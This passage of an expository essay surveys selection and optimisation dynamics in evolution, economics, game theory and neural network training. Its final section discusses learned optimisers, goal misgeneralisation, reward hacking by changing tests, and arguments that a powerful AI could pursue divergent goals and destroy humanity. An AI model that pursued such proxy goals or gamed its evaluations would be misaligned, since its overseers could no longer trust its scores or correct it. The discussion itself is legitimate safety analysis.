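*Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) reports a more precise form of this limit. Within polynomial bounds, evolution can acquire exactly the rules that a learner could find by asking how closely candidate answers correlate with the right ones. Fidalgo and Ye ran a small set of simulations in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) and confirmed that the first kind of rule evolves and parity does not. They also found that mutations with no effect on performance helped populations leave flat regions.

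Valiant's guarantee is unusually strong because it holds from any starting point, but it applies to only one target at a time. He suggested that complex organisms evolved in stages, each of which happened to bring another evolvable target within reach. The theory doesn't guarantee that these stages lead to the best organism overall.

### Survival of the flattest

Even a population that finds the highest peak may be unable to stay there. Mutation scatters offspring around their parents' genotype, and on a narrow peak many of them land much lower. Harris gives a formula for how fast a population settled on a single peak grows in the long run:

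λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary, and ν = σ²/s², where σ is the typical size of a mutation and s is the width of the peak. The formula assumes a bell-shaped peak and mutations that are equally likely in every direction.

The following example has two dimensions. The last column shows what happens if σ² falls to a tenth of its original value.

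| Peak | Height | ν | λ | λ with less mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and narrow | 1.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Low and broad | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At the higher mutation rate, individuals on the lower, broader peak outcompete those on the higher one, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". If one in a thousand individuals started on the broad peak, half the population would be there after about 15 generations. At the lower mutation rate, individuals on the higher peak win.

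Experiments have produced the same reversal. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a contest between two viroids, tiny infectious RNAs that live in plants. One multiplied faster, while the other kept its shape better when mutated. The faster one did better under normal conditions, but the robust one did better when researchers used ultraviolet light to cause more mutations. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports the same pattern in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. The faster population won until researchers added chemicals that raise the mutation rate.

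A simulation of neural networks that copied themselves also fits the theory. According to *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that resistance to mutation is part of fitness, just like speed of reproduction. On that view, the name "survival of the flattest" is misleading, because selection still favours the fittest lineage. But counting one generation's offspring is a poor way to identify that lineage.

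Neural network training has a possible counterpart. Each batch of data has a slightly different loss landscape, which adds noise to the weight updates. The flat minima hypothesis holds that this noise moves the weights out of narrow minima and into broad ones, where networks also do better on new data. New data shift the landscape too, and a shift raises the loss less in a broad minimum. If the loss rises by the steepness times the square of the distance from the minimum, a shift of 0.1 adds 1.0 when the steepness is 100 but only 0.01 when it is 1.

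Kucharavy and colleagues cite studies both for and against the hypothesis. One problem is that flatness depends partly on how a network represents a calculation. A network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 gives the same answers as one that multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the first network's output by only a tenth and doubles the second network's, so the second network's minimum looks sharper.

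Kucharavy and colleagues use the biological model to suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy than with success on new data. A network that recognises a feature in several separate ways can lose one of them without much harm. This explains why a flat minimum resists damage, but a network that resists damage may not have learned anything useful for new cases.

### Locked in by early choices

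Institutions and technologies can also settle on a poor solution because a solution's value depends on how many people already use it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

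Suppose someone who prefers technology A gets 10 from A and 7 from technology B, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. Someone who prefers B gets 10 from B and 7 from A, plus the same bonus. People choose their favourite while neither technology leads by more than 3 adopters. Once one leads by 4, everybody chooses it, so its lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in.

With equal numbers of each kind of person, lock-in occurs after 16 adopters on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. When 60% prefer A, people would be better off on average if everyone used A. But B still wins about one time in six, because enough of its supporters sometimes happen to arrive early. Without the benefit from earlier adopters, neither technology would take over.

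Lock-in can occur without luck. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences. A starts out worth 10 and B worth 4, but A gains 1 and B gains 3 with every ten adoptions. Everyone chooses A, so B stays at 4. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 if the same people had adopted it.

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). QWERTY became established in the 1870s on typewriters that jammed easily. Typists then learned it because offices used it, and offices kept buying it because that was what typists knew. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival layout by August Dvorak seemed so much faster that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days.

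Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the naval experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. In a better-controlled government test from 1956, typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 100 hours to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than typists given extra training on QWERTY.

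Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that people can profit from ending a costly lock-in. If retraining had really paid for itself in ten days, any large office could have retrained its typists. This argument is strong for keyboards, since an office can switch alone, but weaker for arrangements such as which side of the road people drive on, where switching alone is dangerous.

Their criticism doesn't affect Arthur's mathematics, but it considerably weakens its most famous example. The survival of QWERTY shows that early choices can last, but not that this one did much harm.

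### The convention that survives mistakes

In Arthur's model nobody leaves the winning technology. Real people sometimes experiment or make mistakes, and if enough do so at once, the group can switch from one convention to another. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young asked which convention would prevail in the long run. The people in his model look at a sample of recent choices and usually choose the best response to it, but occasionally do something else. As these deviations become rarer, the group spends almost all its time in the conventions that are hardest to upset, which Young called stochastically stable.

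These conventions need not be the best available. In a stag hunt, two hunters who hunt a stag together each get a payoff of 4. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Everyone is better off when all hunt stags than when all hunt hares, but hunting a stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same.

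Suppose ten hunters in a village choose between stags and hares each season. Each picks the better option given last season's choices, but makes a mistake 5% of the time. If everyone is hunting stags, three mistakes in one season are enough to make hares the better choice, and this happens about once in 87 seasons. If everyone is hunting hares, switching back takes eight mistakes in one season, which happens about once in 620 million seasons. The village will therefore hunt hares almost all the time, although everyone would get a third more if they all hunted stags.

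Such results apply to the very long run. With 100 hunters instead of ten, the village would on average keep hunting stags for more than ten billion seasons before mistakes tipped it towards hares. The convention people lived under would therefore depend on the village's history. Change can come much sooner if people respond only to a few neighbours, because a small cluster of mistakes can spread.

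The villagers could also meet and agree to hunt stags together. If they trust one another to keep the agreement, it moves them in a day to a convention they would almost never reach through uncoordinated mistakes.

### Is every feature an adaptation?

If selection can stop at a local peak or favour a robust design over a better one, a trait's existence is poor evidence that it is the best solution to anything. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave a broader version of this warning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are tapering spaces between the arches that support its domes. They exist because a dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces, but they hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, and an observer who knew only the mosaics might think the architect had designed the spaces for them.

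Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of a similar mistake. They said these biologists divided an organism into separate traits and invented a use for each. When one explanation failed, the biologists looked for another without considering that the trait might have no use. Their example was the human chin, which may be a by-product of how different parts of the jaw grow. Other traits may have spread by chance, or may persist because development makes alternatives difficult to produce.

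The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that researchers should still start by looking for a trait's function. Chance and by-products can account for almost anything, so biologists learn more by testing possible functions first. John Maynard Smith defended optimality models on similar grounds. Such a model tests a particular claim about what a trait does and which limits apply, not whether organisms are perfect. Geoffrey Parker, for example, calculated that male dung flies would fertilise the most eggs if they mated for about 41 minutes, and observed an average of about 36. The close match supports his account of the trade-offs, though researchers still have to explain the difference.

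This reply justifies the method when the prediction is precise enough to be proved wrong, but it does not justify inventing a use for a trait after seeing it. The same standard applies to institutions. An economist who assumes that an old form of contract must be efficient because it has survived can always imagine some cost that it saves. The economist could test that explanation by using it to predict which firms use the contract and which do not.

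### Culture as a way past local minima

Bengio proposed in 2012 that culture helps people escape solutions where their own learning would get stuck. He assumed that a brain, like a neural network, learns by small improvements. The brain may then reach what he called an effective local minimum, a state where progress seems to have stopped, whether or not a better state is nearby. He expected this to happen most with abstract concepts, which take many layers of processing to represent.

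Other people can provide hints. A child may see many examples of unfairness without grouping them, but can learn which cases belong together by hearing adults call them unfair. Language also lets people combine parts of each other's ideas, much as sex combines genes from different parents. A whole society can thus search for useful concepts in parallel, and each learner can start from what others have found.

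In 2013, Bengio and Caglar Gulcehre tested whether hints help neural networks learn. The task was to determine whether three simple shapes in an image were all the same. Standard networks did no better than guessing. When they first trained part of a network to identify the shape in each region of the image, the complete network learned the task.

The experiment supports the claim about hints but provides little evidence about how brains learn. With better designs and more data, researchers have since trained much deeper networks without such intermediate lessons, so the difficulties that inspired the theory were partly due to the methods of the time. Culture can also pass on a poor solution. If every teacher gives the same misleading hint, learners will converge on that solution faster than they would alone.

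## Does the process settle down?

Most results about peaks and minima assume that the landscape stays the same while a population or a network moves across it. But a variant's success often depends on what the others around it are doing. When such a variant spreads, it changes the conditions for its rivals and itself, so each adaptation reshapes the landscape. A fixed landscape is the special case in which this effect is too small to matter.

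Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. It can still bring a population to equilibrium. If there are four females for every male, for instance, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. This advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equally numerous. Other kinds of frequency dependence have no such equilibrium.

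### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a population contains three types that beat one another as in the children's game. Individuals meet at random, and each gains 1 for a win, loses 1 for a defeat and gets nothing for a tie. Every win is someone else's defeat, so the average payoff is always zero. Under the replicator equation, in which a type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, the growth rates are

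rock: share of scissors − share of paper

paper: share of rock − share of scissors

scissors: share of paper − share of rock

These three rates add up to zero. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the product of the three shares never changes. If the shares start at 50%, 25% and 25%, their product is 0.03125. With equal shares it would be about 0.037, so the population can never reach that balance. The product would be zero if a type died out, so that can't happen either. The population circles for ever:

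| Point in the cycle | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Growing | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper | Scissors |
| One third | 25% | 50% | 25% | Scissors | Rock |
| Two thirds | 25% | 25% | 50% | Rock | Paper |
| End | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper | Scissors |

Selection acts almost all the time, but mean fitness never rises. Fisher's theorem does not apply because the fitness of each type keeps changing.

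The population keeps to the same circle only if a win adds exactly as much to the payoff as a defeat subtracts. If a win adds more, the population spirals inwards to equal shares, and if a defeat subtracts more, it spirals outwards. Reproducing in separate generations, rather than continuously, also pushes it outwards. With a fitness of 1 plus a tenth of the payoff, the first generation multiplies the shares by 1, 1.025 and 0.975, which reduces their product by about 0.06%. These reductions add up until one type is so rare that chance can eliminate it.

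The best-known example in nature is the side-blotched lizard of California, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in *Nature* in 1996. Males with orange throats hold large territories and take females from their blue-throated neighbours. Males with yellow throats look like females and mate secretly in the orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates closely and keep the yellow ones out. Sinervo and Lively estimated each type's success from field data, and their model predicted oscillations. The three types did rise and fall in turn over six years, but that is only about one round of the cycle, so these data alone cannot show that it repeats. In 2010, Ammon Corl and colleagues found that the three types had coexisted for millions of years, but that lineages had lost at least one type eight times, and the yellow type was among those lost each time.

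Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002) built a similar game from three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrows the poisoner because making poison slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth too. On undisturbed plates, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours, all three strains survived throughout the week-long experiment. In shaken flasks, the poisoners quickly killed the sensitive bacteria, and the resistant strain then displaced the poisoners. The same contest can therefore continue or end with a single winner, depending on how thoroughly the population mixes.

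### Endless improvement and evolutionary suicide

Populations can also keep changing without returning to earlier states. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, his team moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose, which allows between six and seven generations of growth. The team regularly freezes samples so that later bacteria can compete against their ancestors.

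After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew on average about 70% faster than the ancestor in these contests. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013) compared two curves for the rise in fitness. One levels off at a ceiling, while the other,

fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

rises ever more slowly but without limit, where t is the number of generations and a and b are positive constants. The second curve fitted better. When they fitted it to the first 20,000 generations only, it also predicted the later ones well. This is good evidence that the populations were still far from any ceiling, though no finite experiment can show that there is none.

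Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes may explain why the bacteria's fitness has kept rising for so long. Another possibility is that the bacteria alter their own surroundings, making them less constant than the daily routine suggests. In one population, two lineages coexist because one lives partly on the other's waste products, and each does better when it is rare. This frequency dependence developed even though the experiment was designed to keep conditions the same. In 2017, Benjamin Good and colleagues reported signs of long-lasting coexistence between lineages in most of the twelve populations.

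Selection can even drive a population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose every animal spends the same fraction c of its energy fighting for food, and each leaves up to 2(1 − c) surviving offspring. An animal that spends one percentage point more than the others gets about 4% more food and leaves 4% more offspring for the same breeding effort.

When everyone spends half their energy on fighting, each animal leaves one offspring, enough to keep the population steady. If one animal spends 51% instead, it leaves about 1.02, so selection favours more fighting. The advantage of fighting more disappears only when everyone spends 75%. At that point each animal leaves half an offspring on average, and the population halves every generation. At each step, selection favours the animals that leave more offspring than their rivals, even though all of them leave fewer than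 before. But if fights became less frequent as numbers fell, the pressure to fight would ease and the population might recover.

Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) saw something similar in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells cooperate to form spores when they starve. They mixed normal bacteria with cheaters, which benefit from this cooperation but contribute less to it. In some mixtures the cheaters spread until the whole population died out. In others the cheaters persisted, or they alone died out. Living populations can therefore destroy themselves, but this is one of several outcomes. It is also hard to detect in nature because the extinct populations can no longer be studied.

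### What game theory rules out

In rock-paper-scissors, a different rule of adjustment might make the population settle down. Game theorists have asked whether any one rule could do this for every game. They usually mean settling at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may involve chance, such as choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability.

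Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied what they call uncoupled rules, under which a player's next move can depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Natural selection and competition between firms often work this way. For example, a firm can observe a rival's prices more easily than the rival's profits.

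Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule without randomness, meaning one where each player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs, reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. One of their examples has three players in a ring. Each has two options and wants to choose differently from the next player, whatever the third one does. In equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal odds.

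If one of the third player's payoffs changes slightly, the equilibrium moves to a point where the first player's odds are, say, 52 to 48 and the others' are still equal. A rule that always converges must leave the first player at rest there. But the first player's own payoffs haven't changed, and under an uncoupled rule the first player's adjustments can't depend on the third player's payoffs. The first player must therefore also stay at 52 to 48 in the original game, as long as the others play equal odds. By the same argument, no player corrects their own deviation from equal odds.

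This makes a stable equilibrium impossible. If play from all nearby starting points converged to the equilibrium, the region those points fill would have to shrink. Close to the equilibrium, the region's volume shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the three players' rates of self-correction, which are all zero.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that uncoupled players will fail in any particular game. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which they always succeed, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Uncoupled rules can also lead to correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through shared signals such as traffic lights. People who negotiate may learn one another's interests, and their behaviour is then no longer uncoupled.

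*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction on what players know. Its theorem covers every continuous rule without randomness or memory, including rules that use everyone's payoffs. It shows that in one variant of rock-paper-scissors, no such rule meets the paper's test of convergence.

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop inside the set of all possible strategies, which is a solid without holes. A rule that steadily moved every point in the solid onto the loop would shrink the solid into a ring, which is impossible without tearing it.

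The test is demanding because a rule fails if players could keep returning to a state that is not an equilibrium with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Suppose a rule sends players straight towards one chosen equilibrium and stops them at the first equilibrium they meet. Without disturbances they always end at an equilibrium, but the rule still fails because tiny nudges could carry them along the loop, off it and back again. The theorem rules out convergence that withstands such nudges, but convergence in their absence remains possible.

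Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are also rare. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to compute one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, slowing down as the possible gains from switching strategies shrink. But computing that equilibrium can be infeasible, and they suspect that every successful rule has this problem.

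The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching, and there it covers a range of games rather than a single rare one. This extension is weaker than it seems, because it excludes only rules under which players can rest at or return to all the approximate equilibria and nowhere else. In many of the same games, a different rule would lead the players to an exact equilibrium.

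Randomness is another way to avoid the impossibility results. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied uncoupled players who sometimes move at random, and Milionis and colleagues note that such players can almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium. Chance also affects real populations and institutions a great deal, so we can't tell how they will behave from either impossibility theorem alone.

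The theorems also qualify the multiplicative weights algorithm's guarantee of low regret, which concerns only average results over time. Milionis and colleagues point out that those averages can behave well while day-to-day play cycles or is even chaotic. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each type's share averages exactly a third over a full circuit, although the shares never settle at that value.

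### Networks that train against each other

A neural network is usually trained on a fixed loss, so its progress doesn't change its task. This isn't true when two networks compete. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces artificial images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each improvement in one network changes the other's task.

The simplest version has one weight in each network. The first network adjusts its weight x to make the product xy smaller, and the second adjusts its weight y to make it larger. The networks are in balance when both weights are zero. If both follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, the weights circle this point like the populations in rock-paper-scissors. With a learning rate of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and a pair that starts at a distance of 1 from the balance point is 1.64 away after 100 steps.

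One remedy is the extragradient method, in which each network takes a trial step, calculates the gradient at the point where both would land, and then uses that gradient for the real step from its original position. In the example, this shrinks the distance to 0.61 after 100 steps. Milionis and colleagues report proofs that this and several related methods converge in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but no such method is known to work in all games.

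Another remedy is to keep old opponents. A program that learns a game by playing only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat earlier strategies and end up cycling through the same ones. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar to play the computer game StarCraft II against a league that included saved copies of past players, as Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019. The saved copies played a role in training similar to that of rare gene variants in the finches when small seeds returned.

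### The edge of stability

A single network with a fixed loss may not settle smoothly either. If the loss is a parabola with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each jump is larger than the last. The jumps grow when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

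Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which they call sharpness. They used the whole data set for each step, so there was no randomness from batches. In a small network that learned to classify 5,000 images, sharpness rose to 200, the threshold beyond which theory predicted that training would break down. The weights then swung back and forth more and more widely, and after about 215 steps the loss shot up. But it soon fell again, and it kept falling unevenly while sharpness stayed close to 200.

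They found the same pattern in many kinds of network and called it the edge of stability. Smaller steps can avoid it, but they make training slower. In one test, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to stay below the threshold, compared with 1,000 at a higher one.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training doesn't diverge. When the weights swing a distance x to either side of a valley's floor, they add an average of ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so the gradients, averaged over the swings, also push the weights towards wider parts. Larger swings produce a stronger push. Sharpness then drops below the threshold, the swings die down, and sharpness can begin to rise again.

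The team derived an equation for the smooth path that remains after averaging out the swings. Along that path the loss falls steadily, even when the measured loss oscillates. The equation accurately predicted the long-term course of training in a variety of networks, although its derivation is informal and covers only training that uses the whole data set at every step. Why sharpness keeps rising is still unexplained. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a much simpler function, such oscillations can converge, with a final sharpness just below 2/η.

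The learning rate affects where training can settle as well as how fast, because gradient descent cannot stay in a valley that is too narrow for its steps. A network at the edge of stability makes lasting progress while it oscillates, unlike a population in rock-paper-scissors.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps training on new data for long enough may become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

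Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each, it had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The network classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Many of its units had stopped responding or had become similar to one another.

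In another test, a simulated four-legged robot was trained to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed. In this kind of training, the learner's behaviour determines the data it receives, so the data can change even when the surroundings stay the same.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss with an algorithm they call continual backpropagation. It combines ordinary gradient steps with a form of selection among the network's units:

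1. It scores each unit by the strength of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. From time to time, it gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights. In one layer of 512 units, this happened about once every 200 steps.
3. It sets the new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network computes.
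4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of steps, because its score also starts at zero.

The random replacements keep supplying blind variation, as mutation does in a population. A network usually gets such variation only once, from its random starting weights. Dohare and colleagues conclude that learning can continue only if something keeps adding random variation, but their own results do not fully support this. A simple penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 picture tasks. In the walking task, however, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

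Tests that change the task suddenly may exaggerate how much plasticity neural networks lose. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that many changes outside the laboratory, such as those in human language, are gradual.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy.

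At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually became slower at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh cycle (280 billion tokens) in a model with 83 million weights. It started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of the languages instead of switching between them, so sudden changes cannot be the only cause.

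These models are far smaller than leading ones, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that larger scale. All the models lost plasticity even though they were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step much as a penalty on large weights does. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause and no cure. They mention a recent method that Cho and colleagues tested on models with more than a billion weights, but note that the eight tasks in that test may be too few to show whether the method works.

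Developers often avoid the problem by stopping training before release and later training a new network on the old and new data together. The released network stays the same because they have stopped training it, whether or not the training had settled down.

### Institutions that undermine themselves

An institution can persist because nobody gains by being the only one to break its rules, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Greif and Laitin (2004) explain in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* how such an institution could change even without outside events. The institution slowly alters what Greif and Laitin call quasi-parameters, which are conditions that people treat as fixed, such as wealth or loyalties. Its rules may depend on those conditions.

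An institution reinforces itself if the changes it causes allow it to survive in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. People may behave the same way for decades while this happens, either because they do not notice the changes or because they expect everyone else to carry on as before.

Greif and Laitin's main examples are medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities in which powerful clans had to share control. In Genoa, each of the two main clans kept the peace because it feared the other's strength. Peace brought trade, and trade made the city a richer prize, so both clans armed themselves and built networks of supporters. In Venice, each clan expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize power. Every important clan also received a share of the city's gains, whatever its military strength, so it had little reason to arm.

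A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the same growth in wealth could have opposite effects in Genoa and Venice. In Genoa, suppose that two clans each get half the city's income in peacetime, and that a clan that attacks has a 60% chance of taking everything. In Venice, suppose that four clans get a quarter each and that a lone attacker has a 10% chance. Fighting costs 5, or 10 in Genoa when a foreign enemy could exploit the fighting.

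| City income | Genoa: peace or attack | Genoa under foreign threat: peace or attack | Venice: peace or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 or 13 | 15 or 8 | 7.5 or −2 |
| 80 | 40 or 43 | 40 or 38 | 20 or 3 |

As income rises from 30 to 80, peace in Genoa comes to depend on the foreign threat, while in Venice the advantage of peace grows.

Genoa's history follows this pattern. From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and Genoa's clans cooperated and expanded their trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew him away. Before 1154 Genoa had been peaceful even without a foreign threat, but now it was richer, and it fell into a long civil war.

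In 1194 the clans agreed to hire an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He was paid at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he had an interest in stopping any clan from doing so. This kept the peace for a time, but the clans continued to arm and recruit followers, and eventually this arrangement collapsed too.

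Venice, by contrast, gradually limited the power of its ruler, the Doge. The city chose him through a long series of committees, partly by lot, and no family could have more than one member on any committee. Clan loyalties seem to have weakened over time, which made the arrangement more secure.

Genoa alternated between peace and war, but it did not return to its earlier state as a population in rock-paper-scissors does, because each period of peace left the city richer and its clans better armed. An institution that undermines itself can also look stable until its rules stop working, while the shares of rock, paper and scissors keep changing visibly. A long period of calm is therefore weak evidence that an institution will last, unless one also knows how the conditions behind it are changing.

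Two cities are not enough to confirm the theory, especially since Greif and Laitin already knew both outcomes. They also acknowledge that Venice may have begun with a more equal balance between clans and had a series of able leaders. A stronger test is to identify the changing conditions first and then predict the outcome, as Greif and Laitin did for two modern countries. They predicted that politics based on nationality would weaken in Estonia, because young Russian speakers had reasons to assimilate. In Nigeria, they expected ethnic politics to persist, because groups that obtained their own state within the federation received a share of its oil revenue.

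## Does a selected system pursue what it was selected for?

Genoa's clans hired the *podestà* to keep the peace, but his own reason for keeping it was to be paid. Similarly, a system produced by selection or training can seek something other than what the process selected for, if it seeks anything at all.

### Purpose and goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what some process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. The paper uses "optimiser" only for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it contains. On this account, plants follow rules of thumb that natural selection has favoured. Humans also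 make plans, but few people plan to make their genes more common.

Many human goals are proxies, things that went along with reproductive success during selection and that people now pursue in its place. Sweetness was a sign of energy-rich food, but people now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides practically no energy. Sexual desire led to children, but people now use contraception. High-status men in small-scale societies tend to have more children, but many people now put off having children to advance their careers. At South Korea's 2023 birth rates, women would have an average of 0.72 children, about a third of the number needed to replace the population, even though food and medical care are plentiful.

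Training can leave the same kind of gap. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things both earn the full reward, so training doesn't favour either agent. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the first agent will still find the door, while the second may go to a red object just as skilfully.

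Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system's skills carry over to new conditions but its aim does not. It can happen even when the developers reward exactly what they want. In reward hacking, by contrast, the system scores well without doing what the developers intended, for example by changing the test that measures its work.

### From contraception to AI

The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI systems runs roughly as follows:

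1. Natural selection favours whatever raises genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and its relatives' offspring.
2. Selection produced humans, who make plans, but it did not give them the goal of spreading their genes.
3. In ancestral conditions, seeking food, sex and allies served fitness well enough for the difference to matter little.
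4. Technology then allowed people to satisfy those desires in ways that no longer serve fitness.
5. Training also shapes a network by its measured performance, and it may produce a network that makes plans.
6. The network's goals may therefore differ from what the developers measured, and nobody may notice while those goals produce good scores.
7. If the network later gains much more power over its surroundings, it may satisfy its goals in ways that its developers never tested and would not want.

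Hubinger and colleagues used evolution mainly to explain their concepts. They called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a gap can exist, but did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on it much more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. They say the AI may prefer something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could destroy humanity in pursuing it.

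The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim more broadly: even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other conditions. Soares argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small difference between what people sought and what kept them healthy became a big one once they could make fast food.

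*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that love for children and genetic fitness are separate things that usually go together, because parents would probably go on loving children who had somehow given up their genomes. This is its answer to the claim that people have not drifted very far from what selection favoured, since most still care about children. Things that usually go together tend to stop doing so at the extremes. The sweetest fruit on a tree may well have the most energy, but a search for sweetness among all the substances a chemist can make leads to products such as sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides almost no energy.

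Critics answer that human desires are much easier to predict from what people enjoy. An observer 100,000 years ago might not have foreseen ice cream, but could reasonably have predicted that humans would still like sweet food, friends and sex. If so, the human case shows that fitness is a poor guide to what people want, but not that their wants were unpredictable.

The human case shows that a selection process can produce planners whose goals differ from what it selects for. But it is only one case, so it cannot show how often this happens. The later steps of the argument also depend on training resembling evolution in the respects that matter for goals.

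### Objections and replies

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the basic objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to betray. The evolution argument doesn't need such goals if fitness is treated as the counterpart of a training loss, but it is much less clear that fitness is the right counterpart.

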